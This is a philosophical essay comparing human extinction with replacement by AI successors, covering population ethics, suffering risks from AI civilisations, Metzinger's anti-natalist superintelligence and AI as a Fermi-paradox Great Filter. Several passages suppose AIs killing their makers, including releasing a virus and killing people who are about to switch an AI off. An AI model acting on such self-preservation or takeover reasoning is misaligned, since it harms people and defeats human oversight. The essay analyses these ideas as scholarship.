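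The usual objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who in 1958 imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian would apparently have to approve of using it. This objection is powerful when the alternative is survival, but much weaker here, because humanity dies out in both cases and preferring the empty universe doesn't require killing anyone. Simon Knutsson, who writes about empty worlds from a suffering-focused point of view, also rules out violence.

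A milder view holds that only some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh. If −5 is that bad, B is worse than extinction, while A may be better. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* argues that such a principle need not make extinction desirable all things considered, since we can combine it with other values.

David Benatar's case against having children would also count against A. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless someone is deprived of it. He concludes that any life with some pain is worse for the person than never existing. Mogensen replies by comparing two short lives. The first has a mild pleasure of +1 in each of two periods and no pain, and Benatar says that such a life would be no worse than never existing. The second has great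 happiness (+5) in the first period and mild pain (−1) in the second. If the second life is better than the first, as it seems to be, it can't be worse than never existing either.

### Wild animals and the unconscious successor

C ties with extinction only because the example leaves out animals. If humanity died out without a successor, wild animals would still live on Earth. An AI civilisation that covered the planet with solar panels and factories might leave no room for them.

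On the total view, that would make C worse than extinction if most wild animals have good lives, and better if most don't. Mogensen considers the evidence inconclusive. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of these die soon after birth, but this doesn't show what their lives are like. On a critical-level view, C could be better than extinction even if most animals have good lives, because those lives are probably below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Negative utilitarians would favour C because an Earth with no animals, only machines that feel nothing, would contain no suffering.

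### If we don't know which theory is right

Waiting for a theory without serious flaws won't solve the problem, because several impossibility theorems show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of very plausible conditions. Greaves notes that every known theorem of this kind includes the condition that a theory avoid the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. The total view satisfies all the other conditions, so someone willing to accept the repugnant conclusion can keep the rest.

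Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, propose weighting each theory's evaluation of the options by how likely we think the theory is to be true. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this approach favours the options that rank higher on the total and critical-level views, even if we think those views are probably false. In the example, no number of minds at +1 can bring the average below 1, so there is a limit to how strongly the average view counts against A, while the total view counts more strongly for A with every extra mind. With enough minds, someone who thought the average view far more likely would still rank A above extinction, if it makes sense to compare the two theories on one scale.

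A large population doesn't settle whether B is better than extinction, because the total and critical-level views can disagree at any population size. If we give each view a 50% chance of being right, B comes out 225 billion units better than extinction when the critical level is 0.5, but 50 billion units worse when it is 1.

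## Could an AI future be worse than an empty one?

The worked example assumed that future B would contain 100 billion miserable minds. Some writers think a real AI civilisation could contain far more misery than that, and more than Earth has ever held. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) points out that futures in which humans die out could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. People who study this danger use the term s-risk, short for suffering risk, for an event that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. If AI successors make that risk large enough, total extinction would be less bad than replacement by AI.

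### Where the suffering would come from

An AI civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could run far more minds than Earth supports, because Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light and living things use only part of that. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, infers that multiplying intelligent computation would probably multiply suffering too, unless suffering was exceedingly rare in it. Even if each unit of sunlight supported only a millionth as much suffering as it does on Earth, the total would be about 2,000 times Earth's.

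Computation need not involve suffering, so the argument also needs a reason to expect that some of these minds would suffer. One possible reason is simulation. A superintelligence that wanted to know what aliens it might meet could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and most of the simulated animals might die painfully soon after birth. An AI at war could simulate many possible battles before choosing a strategy, much as a chess program plays out moves. If accuracy required enough detail, the simulated soldiers might feel their wounds. Tomasik doubts that planning will ever be possible without some kind of simulation. But a planner also has a reason to leave out whatever doesn't affect the answer, and nobody knows how often it could leave out the feelings.

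A second source of suffering could be the software itself. Many AI systems learn from reward and punishment, and an advanced civilisation might run such learners everywhere as small parts of larger programs. Tomasik calls them "suffering subroutines" if they resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough that we would consider them to suffer. The program as a whole might feel nothing and have no reason to check whether its parts suffer.

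Conflict between AIs could make the future worse than an empty one, because an AI may gain from threatening cruelty. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable cause of suffering on a vast scale is advanced technology in the hands of agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals. Suppose an AI that cares about sentient beings controls a star that another AI wants. The second AI can threaten to create a billion minds and torture them unless it gets the star. The threat works only if the first AI cares about those minds, so a universe of wholly indifferent AIs might be safer in this respect than one where some are compassionate.

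Finally, the successors may need workers. Tomasik expects that even an AI devoted to paperclips would want intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, engineers to design them, and perhaps sentient creatures to experiment on. If the workers could suffer, the AI would have no reason to care unless their suffering reduced output. Farming is a precedent, since few farmers want to hurt chickens, but breeding and housing them for productivity has left many in chronic pain. The parallel is imperfect because farmers start with an animal that already feels pain, while an AI could design its workers from scratch.

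### What each theory needs to be true

These scenarios show that an AI future could contain terrible suffering, but that possibility alone doesn't make total extinction better. Let *H* be the expected happiness in the successors' future and *S* the expected suffering, both averaged over everything that might happen. Let *w* be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Leaving aside animals and aliens, total extinction is better if *w* × *S* is greater than *H*.

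Three claims are easy to confuse. The possibility claim is that *S* is above zero. The expectation claim is that *S* is greater than *H*. The priority claim is that *w* is greater than 1, perhaps without limit. No forecast could establish the priority claim, because it is a claim about ethics.

| View | Weight on suffering (*w*) | Total extinction is better if there is |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | More expected suffering than expected happiness |
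| Extra weight for suffering | For example, 10 | More than a tenth as much expected suffering as happiness |
| Only extreme suffering is beyond compensation | No limit for extreme suffering | Any chance of extreme suffering |
| Simplest asymmetry | No limit for miserable lives | Any chance of miserable lives |
| Negative utilitarianism | No limit | Any chance of suffering |

So someone who holds the total view needs the expectation claim, while a negative utilitarian needs only the possibility claim. The two could agree on every fact and still rank the outcomes differently.

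Tomasik's best-known estimate is that humans or their descendants have roughly a 70% chance of causing more suffering than they prevent if they colonise space. The estimate leaves out happiness, which he says colonisation might also increase, so it doesn't support the expectation claim. It also covers only futures that humans or their descendants shape. He is less definite about a paperclip AI, which he thinks might cause much more suffering than an AI with humane goals, or might cause less.

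One objection to the views without a limit is that, on a strict version, a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single successor is tortured would make an otherwise blissful AI civilisation worse than nothing. Defenders answer that the total view has the reverse problem, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of enough bliss could outweigh the certain agony of billions.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

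Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that reaches the priority claim by studying us. It respects our interests and is better than we are at moral reasoning, so the scenario involves no alignment problem. It discovers that conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more often than they realise, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance of happiness and suffering over their lives. It also finds that suffering is more than the negative of happiness, because it involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control. We already think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.

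The AI concludes that it should minimise suffering. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It also knows that we won't agree, because evolution has given us what Metzinger calls existence bias, a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. Metzinger takes anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence is bad, to imply that humanity should end peacefully by having no more children.

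Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thinking, not a prediction. He admits that the premise about how much we suffer may be false, or might become false through meditation, drugs or brain technology. But even if all humans became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would still suffer.

The scenario relies less on the AI's authority than it appears to. Metzinger denies that there are moral facts for the AI to discover, so the AI can only make our own values consistent. Its conclusion should therefore persuade only people whose values, once made consistent, give priority to reducing suffering. The argument also doesn't explain why not existing would be in anyone's interest, since nobody can enjoy it any more than they can suffer from it.

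David Benatar's asymmetry would fill that gap. It holds that absent pain is good, but absent pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Benatar argues that we are sad for people who suffer in a distant country, but when we hear that an island is uninhabited, we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived there. A critic can answer that we don't celebrate for the miserable people who might have lived there either, which suggests that we don't think about people who never exist.

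### Would these arguments spare AI minds?

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor interprets the superintelligence's verdict as being about biological existence. This fits the story, in which the AI blames evolution for our suffering and self-deception. Metzinger also wonders whether the AI would have solved the problem of suffering for itself. If it had, its plan could end in replacement, with humanity gone and the AI still running.

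Metzinger thinks a rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw no reason to continue. But this one would have a reason, because if it switched itself off, wild animals would go on suffering and another intelligent species might evolve. If it couldn't suffer, it would serve its purpose better by looking after the planet than by shutting down.

Metzinger is much less trusting of the machines we might actually build. He has long called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, and in *Why we should worry about computer suffering* he wants a ban on all AI research until we can make sure that conscious machines won't have hellish lives. *The problem of artificial suffering* (Mlsbt, 2021) summarises his fear as an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in unpleasant conscious experience. Copying makes this worse, since one suffering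 mind could become millions. Metzinger doesn't compare replacement with total extinction, but these reasons favour an empty world over successors whose capacity for suffering nobody understood.

Benatar's asymmetry does not depend on having a body, so it implies that even a conscious AI with a wonderful life and one mild pain would be harmed by coming into existence. An AI that never suffered would not be harmed, but it would be no better off for existing. If we judge outcomes by the harm to those who come into existence, total extinction is therefore at least as good as replacement by any kind of AI.

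Benatar also has a separate argument, which Knutsson cites, about the quality of life. He thinks human life is "actually quite awful", full of discomfort and frustrated desires, and that biases make people report being happier than they are. This argument depends on what humans are like. Engineers might build minds without hunger, chronic pain or self-deception, so someone persuaded only by this argument could want humanity to end and still welcome artificial successors, as Derek Shiller does.

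### Would a capable AI cause much suffering?

A capable AI may have little reason to create suffering. Pain is a crude way to control a machine if its designers can change its program, and misery might make a worker less effective. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would gain nothing from suffering itself. These are good reasons to doubt that misery would be everywhere, but suffering could still occur as a by-product or be used as a threat. With enough minds, even a rare by-product could add up to more than all the suffering on Earth.

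Happy minds may also take no more resources to make than unhappy ones. If a program can learn from pain, perhaps it can learn equally well from pleasures of different strengths. An indifferent AI would then have no systematic reason to produce more suffering than happiness, and the two might roughly cancel out on the total view, though not for anyone who gives suffering priority.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who gives priority to suffering, also argued in 2021 that suffering can be terrible on its own, whereas many people think a really good future needs a complicated mixture of things, such as freedom, friendship, discovery and contact with reality. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world containing only intense mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. The first may be good but not very good, while the second is vastly worse than nothing.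 If that is right, producing minds carelessly would do more harm than good even if pleasure and pain took the same resources to produce. DiGiovanni concedes that describing only the pleasure as mindless slightly biases the comparison, and that the argument has less force for people who think happiness is all that matters.

Another reply is that human-run futures carry similar risks. People might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate them for entertainment, or run programs that suffer for profit. Tomasik adds that our descendants would tend to simulate creatures like themselves, which are more likely to be sentient than whatever a stranger kind of mind would simulate. DiGiovanni thinks, very tentatively, that unaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. This reply doesn't show that replacement is better than extinction. But anyone who prefers an empty universe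 to an AI-run one because of these risks has to explain why they don't also prefer it to human survival. Some accept that they do.

### DiGiovanni and the optimists

DiGiovanni was responding to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. They found that extrapolating from today's humans and animals gives no clear answer. Their model's result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They are optimistic instead because of what they expect future agents to want. Such agents will probably value some of what we value or things we are neutral about, they argue, and it would be strange if those agents valued exactly what we find terrible. With powerful technology, future agents should therefore produce more good than bad.

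DiGiovanni objects first to the ethics. Suppose one world has a billion people at +100 who never suffer, for a total of 100 billion. A second world has a billion people in agony at −100 and 3 trillion whose lives are barely good at +0.1, for a total of 200 billion. The total view ranks the second world higher. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion, and DiGiovanni thinks it is a serious reason to believe that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. One of his readers pointed to a less drastic alternative, a view on which trivial pleasures can never outweigh agony but great goods can. On that view, an AI future containing both great goods and agony might still be better than nothing. DiGiovanni thinks it would be wrong to accept some people's agony even for other people's great happiness, and the two sides seem to have a basic disagreement about this.

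To estimate whether our descendants would relieve more suffering among aliens than they caused, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite. DiGiovanni also disputes this assumption. He thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, because the values that spread furthest will tend to favour creating more life, including life that suffers. That change alone reverses their result. Both ratios are guesses, so the estimate is weak evidence for either side.

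Brauner and Grosse-Holz have an answer that doesn't depend on the ratio. The universe may not stay empty without us, so even people who give priority to suffering might want humanity to survive if whoever came instead would be worse. DiGiovanni replies that if the chance of others coming is 30%, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess, those others would have to cause more than 3.3 times as much harm as we would for this argument to hold.

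He also argues that Greaves and Ord's result about moral uncertainty doesn't automatically favour having successors, even in very large numbers. As the number of minds grows, the stakes grow without limit on a view that gives suffering priority, just as they do on the total view.

The dispute is about human survival, and much of it doesn't apply to replacement by AI. The optimists rely on future agents sharing our considered values, and DiGiovanni worries partly about the human wish to spread life. An unaligned AI might have neither those values nor that wish. We could then only guess at the side effects of its actions, which could make the future slightly good, slightly bad or, given the number of minds, enormously bad.

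### The charge of wanting to destroy the world

R. N. Smart's painless weapon is the most famous version of this charge, but the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised it against his own theory in 1955. Toby Ord wrote in 2013 that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destruction "even by violent means". In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

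Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that the theories held by critics of negative utilitarianism face a parallel objection. Traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total welfare would be slightly greater. This holds even if Earth is already a paradise without suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument of this kind in 1984, but Knutsson finds that academics have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite the objection to negative utilitarianism.

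Knutsson thinks the utilitarian's killing is harder to defend. We sometimes accept killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down an animal in agony. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such precedent. One critic replied that negative utilitarianism is still further from what most people want, because it gives no weight to anything good in a life, even things the person living it values.

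Both sides can say that violence would be a mistake in practice, since it would wreck cooperation. Tomasik recommends bargaining with people who want to colonise space, so that they take more care to prevent suffering. But Knutsson's defence only compares the two utilitarian theories. Someone who thinks mass killing is wrong whatever the total can reject both and still rank an empty universe above a miserable one.

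Negative utilitarians have a further reason to oppose extinction caused by AI. Knutsson notes that an AI that killed everyone might expand beyond Earth to get more resources and create vastly more sentient beings than it had killed.

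## Does the silence of the sky show how civilisations end?

If AIs often killed their makers and then expanded into space, astronomers might expect to have noticed such an AI by now. They have found no sign of any other civilisation, biological or machine. Some scientists suspect that civilisations usually end before they can spread, and the radio astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI ends them.

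### How extinction came to seem a cosmic loss

The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1950. According to an essay in The Conversation by the historian Thomas Moynihan, a group of nuclear scientists had been laughing about a New Yorker cartoon of aliens on their way to lunch, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in earnest where everybody was. In 1975, Michael Hart argued that if old civilisations were common, their absence from Earth needed explaining. In 1980, Frank Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist, because self-copying probes would have let them explore the whole galaxy.

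Moynihan, who also tells this history in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), argues that before about 1700 people generally assumed that the universe contained as much value as it could, and therefore that beings like us lived on other planets. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces an etching from Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* that shows our stellar neighbourhood full of such planets.

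On this assumption, human extinction hardly mattered. The astronomer Edmond Halley thought comets had wiped out whole worlds of species, but human civilisation had come back each time. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked the philosopher Denis Diderot whether humans would die out, he said yes, but that the same two-legged animal would evolve again after several million years. In 1750, a British astronomer thought the loss of the whole Earth would be no more important than a single birth or death on it.

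This confidence faded between about 1750 and 1830. Claude-Nicolas Le Cat wrote a history of the Earth with the usual cycles of ruin and renewal, but joked that our fossils would interest the inhabitants of the next world "if there be any". Baron d'Holbach ridiculed the belief that beings like us lived on other planets, and noted that this belief had kept people from seeing that our species could disappear for good. In 1802, Wilhelm Olbers suggested that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the ruins of a shattered planet. Immanuel Kant worried that a more intelligent offshoot of humanity might displace the rest of us, an early version of the fear of replacement.

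People stopped taking other civilisations for granted long before they had any evidence that there weren't any. Nobody had yet searched the sky for signals. Moynihan gives much of the credit for the change to geologists, who realised that the Earth had once had no life and that many species had already vanished.

*Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that Moynihan's story is too cheerful and that he shares the technological optimism of the space tycoons he criticises. This mainly challenges the moral he draws. We can agree that belief in a populated cosmos made extinction look trivial without agreeing that humanity must now embrace new technologies to fulfil its potential.

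The astronomer Martin Rees has made the same contrast more recently. He told Clark and Hornsby (2020), in *The Future Prospects for Humanity*, that there may be no life in our galaxy except on Earth, which would make its destruction "not merely a terrestrial disaster but a cosmic disaster". He told TerraDaily it was equally possible that the universe already teems with life. In that case, Rutt writes in *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, our extinction "would silence one voice in a chorus". Rutt thinks this would still be a real loss, because no civilisation can be repeated, but he also finds the case hopeful, since it would mean that some civilisations survive.

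Rees was talking about the end of all life on Earth, not just humanity. In a 2003 article, he imagined genetically engineered life or "exotic machines" spreading Earth's influence through the galaxy. An AI successor might therefore prevent what he would call a cosmic disaster, at least if he thought the machines worth having.

At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk said we should assume that life and consciousness are extremely rare and may exist only here, like "a tiny candle in a vast darkness" (World Economic Forum transcript). He joked that his company had 9,000 satellites in orbit and had never had to steer one around an alien spaceship. Fortune (2026) connects the candle image to his interest in the Fermi paradox and quotes a similar post from 2023.

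Musk concludes that we should settle other planets so that what he calls the candle of consciousness doesn't go out. But that consciousness wouldn't have to be human. Conscious machines could keep the candle burning after we had gone, as Daniel Faggella hopes they will. If the machines felt nothing, it would go out just as it would in total extinction.

### Garrett's case for AI as the Great Filter

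Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early, and then superintelligence. He expects rival groups to use AI as a weapon even before it becomes superintelligent, and it might make decisions so fast that a conflict escalates into nuclear war. He also suggests that a superintelligence might later find that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because he sees no lasting advantage for an AI in having a biological body that needs so much maintenance.

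A civilisation spread over several planets would be safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from its mistakes, and people could test dangerous systems in isolated places. But Garrett notes that superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same gap, and infers that they typically last only 100–200 years after they start communicating by radio.

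He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the number of suitable planets per star, by the chances that life, intelligence and technology develop on them, and by the lifetime *L*. Garrett takes the astronomical terms together to be about 0.1 per year. For the biological and technological terms he uses another 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. The number of civilisations is then:

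*N* = 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01 × *L*

If *L* is 100–200 years, there are only one or two civilisations at a time, and it is no surprise that we haven't heard from any.

The estimate is consistent with the silence, but so are many others. Garrett mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his second 0.1. If the right value were a ten-millionth, civilisations could last ten million years each and *N* would still be only 0.1, so silence would be normal even if AI never harmed anybody.

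Radio silence is also weaker evidence of short lifetimes than it may seem. Garrett says that radio leakage as faint as ours would be extremely hard to detect, even from nearby stars. He gets his range for *L* by forecasting our own future and applying that forecast to every other civilisation, not by observing any.

### Why replacement would not explain the silence

The standard objection to treating AI as the Great Filter accepts that AI may be deadly. It goes as follows:

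1. If an AI kills its makers and survives, the planet still has a technological civilisation.
2. Machines can travel between stars more easily than living creatures, because they need no air or food and can wait thousands of years.
3. If the AI expands, it should become at least as visible as its makers would have been, for example through probes or large structures around stars.
4. Replacement by expanding AI therefore doesn't explain why we see nothing.

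*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) raises this objection to Garrett. The window of 100–200 years may apply to the biological civilisation, but we should also be able to find the machines that replace it. One reader asked what would happen to the galaxy over a very long time if even one superintelligence outlived its makers.

Garrett provides much of the objection himself. He writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter that stops progress within a few centuries, but that filter would have to stop the machines too. Of his two disasters, the nuclear war could do so by destroying the computers along with the people, but the virus would kill only the people and leave the AI free to expand.

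His optimistic numbers make the problem worse. They imply about one new civilisation a century, or 50 million in five billion years. We could easily miss nearly all of them, because radio signals pass by and are gone, but an AI that settled the galaxy could still be there. If just one civilisation in a million had left such an AI behind, there would have been 50 such AIs.

Space colonies raise a similar difficulty. Another reader of Centauri Dreams thought a superintelligence would reach any colony before the colonists did. If so, moving to Mars wouldn't protect anyone, but an AI that could pursue settlers across a solar system could probably also travel to other stars, and might become visible to us. If it couldn't leave its planet, the settlers would survive, and their descendants might become visible instead.

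AI could still explain the silence. It might destroy its makers and then break down, which would be total extinction. Or it might replace them but not spread to other stars, or at least remain hard to detect.

### Could the machines be quiet?

Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio defend the idea that alien machines may be quiet in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They expect machines to overtake human brains, perhaps within a century or two, because brains have chemical and metabolic limits. Technological civilisation has existed for a few thousand years at most, but the machines that succeed it might last for billions. If other planets have followed the same path, nearly all intelligence beyond Earth is electronic, and we would be very unlikely to observe a civilisation during its brief biological stage.

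If aliens are machines that can last for billions of years, the Fermi paradox seems worse, because they have had that long to arrive. Rees and Livio reply that aggression and expansion come from natural selection, which they think will play no part in the evolution of machines. The machines might therefore lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

Their proposal is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that we will be unable to understand the machines' motives or intentions. If so, we can't assume that the machines will want to expand, but we can't assume they will be contemplative either, and practically all of them would have to be to explain the silence.

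In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the earth scientist Craig Walton replies to Rees and Livio that natural selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, if some copies do better than others. An AI that spread between stars would have to adapt each copy to local materials and energy sources. It also couldn't keep the copies identical, because messages between distant stars take years to arrive. Different versions would emerge and compete, and only an AI that never expanded could be sure of avoiding this.

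This argument shows that machines would evolve once they started spreading, but not that they would start spreading in the first place. One of Walton's readers pointed out that organisms usually move to places much like the ones they left, and nothing in space is like home. The reader thought that space travel might be the Great Filter, perhaps even for AIs. Walton answered that our machines are already leaving the solar system, and that he wouldn't fear an AI that couldn't colonise space.

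Walton also finds it contrived that an AI would be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers and then never expand. Rees and Livio don't say that the machines kill anyone, so this is a better reply to those who think AI is both lethal and quiet. An AI could conceivably kill everyone because they were about to switch it off, and have a goal that it could achieve on one planet. But it is hard to believe that every lethal AI would be like that, especially if some sought more energy or a base elsewhere in case of accidents.

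Walton thinks it more plausible that either superintelligence destroys itself along with its makers, or we are the first civilisation in the galaxy to come close to building it. He prefers the second explanation because researchers keep finding more ways in which the Earth is unusual. If he is right, we can't infer from the silence how our own AI will turn out, and humanity could be the first and only victim of an AI that then fills the galaxy.

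A variation on the quiet answer is that machines do spread but are hard to detect. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational AI advisers would talk a civilisation out of galactic expansion if its motives were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev disagrees, because a few distant outposts would take few resources and would help any civilisation survive a disaster. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of its age.

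Ivliev expects such machines to copy themselves slowly and under tight control, because a strategic AI would treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk. Even so, he estimates that they could number between a million and a billion within a few million years. If an old civilisation had launched them, he thinks some should have reached the Sun's neighbourhood by now. He therefore takes the absence of artefacts as evidence that no such civilisation arose within reach of us, whether its expansion was loud or quiet.

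This is less convincing for quiet probes than for huge structures. Nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule out a dormant, suitcase-sized probe on an asteroid. The harder such probes are to detect, the less our failure to detect any suggests that none exist.

Other civilisations may also use technology that our searches aren't designed to find. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) proposes that rapid technological change shortens the time in which we could detect them. A civilisation might fall silent only because it had stopped using radio.

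### How much the silence can tell us

An invented example shows how much the silence can change our minds. Suppose we first consider five explanations equally likely. Three of them make silence so far certain, and the other two give it only a 10% chance.

| What usually happens | Before looking | Chance of silence | After finding silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations almost never begin | 20% | 100% | 31% |
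| Many begin, but they destroy themselves and their machines | 20% | 100% | 31% |
| Many begin, and AI replaces them but stays quiet | 20% | 100% | 31% |
| Many begin, and AI replaces them and expands | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Many begin, survive and expand | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The silence makes both kinds of expansion much less likely, but the first three explanations remain exactly as likely as one another. Someone who starts out thinking that life is extremely rare, or that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, will go on thinking so.

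The 10% may also be too low. If an expanding AI had taken over the Earth a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so nobody would be here to observe it. We could therefore find our neighbourhood empty even if such AIs were fairly common elsewhere. Galaxies too distant for anyone there to have reached us are better evidence, though we could hope to see only large structures in them.

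We would need other evidence to separate the first explanation from the second. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) takes an example from Nick Bostrom, who imagines that we find traces of primitive life on Mars. If life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin could hardly be the hard step, and the filter would more likely come later. The filter could still lie in our past, for instance in the evolution of complex cells.

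Even if we knew that most civilisations destroyed themselves, we would not know that AI was the cause, because other explanations also fit the silence. *Fermi and Lotka* suggests that there may be no single filter, only poor odds of surviving for long in a dangerous universe. The astrophysicist Adam Frank has asked whether other civilisations used up their resources and wrecked their climates, and Garrett's own account includes nuclear war.

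If civilisations almost never begin, the silence isn't evidence that ours will die out, but if many begin and then destroy themselves, we should be more worried about our own survival.

We would not learn which ending is better in either case. Suppose astronomers found that a thousand civilisations had died out along with their machines and one had left an AI behind. Total extinction would be the usual ending, but whether it was the worse one would depend on what that AI was doing with its planet.

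## How likely is it that other civilisations would follow us?

If humanity died out and left no successor, others might still use what we left behind. Another species could evolve intelligence on Earth, and would have about a billion years to do so. A civilisation could also arrive from elsewhere in the universe. One might already be on its way, or there might be no others.

### A second intelligent species on Earth

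*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Robin Hanson and three colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. That is nearly twice as long as animals have existed.

How much evolution would have to repeat depends on what kills us. A pandemic that infected only humans would leave apes, elephants and crows alive. The oldest known members of the human branch lived 6 or 7 million years ago, so there would be time for a similar change to happen more than a hundred times. But a large enough asteroid could kill the other animals too. If only bacteria survived, evolution would have to produce complex cells, large animals and intelligence again.

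Having enough time does not guarantee another civilisation if one of these steps was a fluke. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the path from dead matter to a civilisation includes several "hard steps", each of which would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/*a*). The table applies this formula to the 1.1 billion years we have left, using invented values of *a*.

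| Average wait for each step | Animals survive (one step to repeat) | Only bacteria survive (three steps to repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 99.6% | 91% |
| 1 billion years | 67% | 10% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 0.02% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | Practically zero |

We can't tell from the history of life which row is right. Observers only find themselves on planets where every step was finished in time, and on such planets the hard steps are spread out roughly evenly, however improbable each one was. The time left over after the last step is about as long as a typical gap. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of hard steps. If Earth's habitable period lasts 5.4 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, there were about four (5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9). Using the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared instead gives about twelve, and they settle on at least six as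 a middle estimate. But the calculation assumes that hard steps exist, and doesn't show that intelligence was one of them.

Other evidence weakly suggests that intelligence is hard to evolve. Multicellular life evolved independently more than 25 times, but only one species has built spacecraft. The astronomer David Kipping estimated in 2020 that life probably starts quickly on planets like the early Earth, but gave odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence is slow to follow. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2021. Under their main assumptions, there was only about a 3% probability that Earth's chance of producing intelligent life was ever above 1%.

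In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps. They argued that complex life may have had to wait for the environment to change, for instance for oxygen to build up in the air, and then appeared without needing much luck. A step may also look unique only because the first species to take it shut out its competitors, or because its rivals left no trace. If they are right, another civilisation would have a fairly good chance of arising after our extinction, since the oxygen would still be there and we would no longer be shutting out competitors. Even if evolution had to start again from bacteria, it might go faster than the first time, when simple cells took about two billion years to give rise to complex ones.

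The chance of a second intelligent species evolving is therefore anywhere from negligible to very high if other animals survive, and lower if they don't. Such a species would not necessarily build a civilisation. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has had cities for only about 6,000.

### How far others could travel

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to spread between stars could also spread between galaxies with modest amounts of energy and resources. It would surround a star with solar collectors and use the power to launch probes that copy themselves on arrival. They estimate that colonists from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes the lack of any sign of them more puzzling than if we consider only the Milky Way.

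The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook uses an estimate that we could ever affect only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. Lukas Finnveden calculated in 2019 that probes leaving now at 80% of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are about 10 billion light years away today. A civilisation that set out five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times as much space as we can, while one that sets out ten billion years from now could reach only 15% as much. After about 100 billion years, nobody will be able to leave their own group of galaxies, which in our case contains a little over 50.

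Anyone who came from far away would therefore have to start within a limited period. Whether anyone will depends on how often civilisations arise.

### Replacing single guesses with ranges

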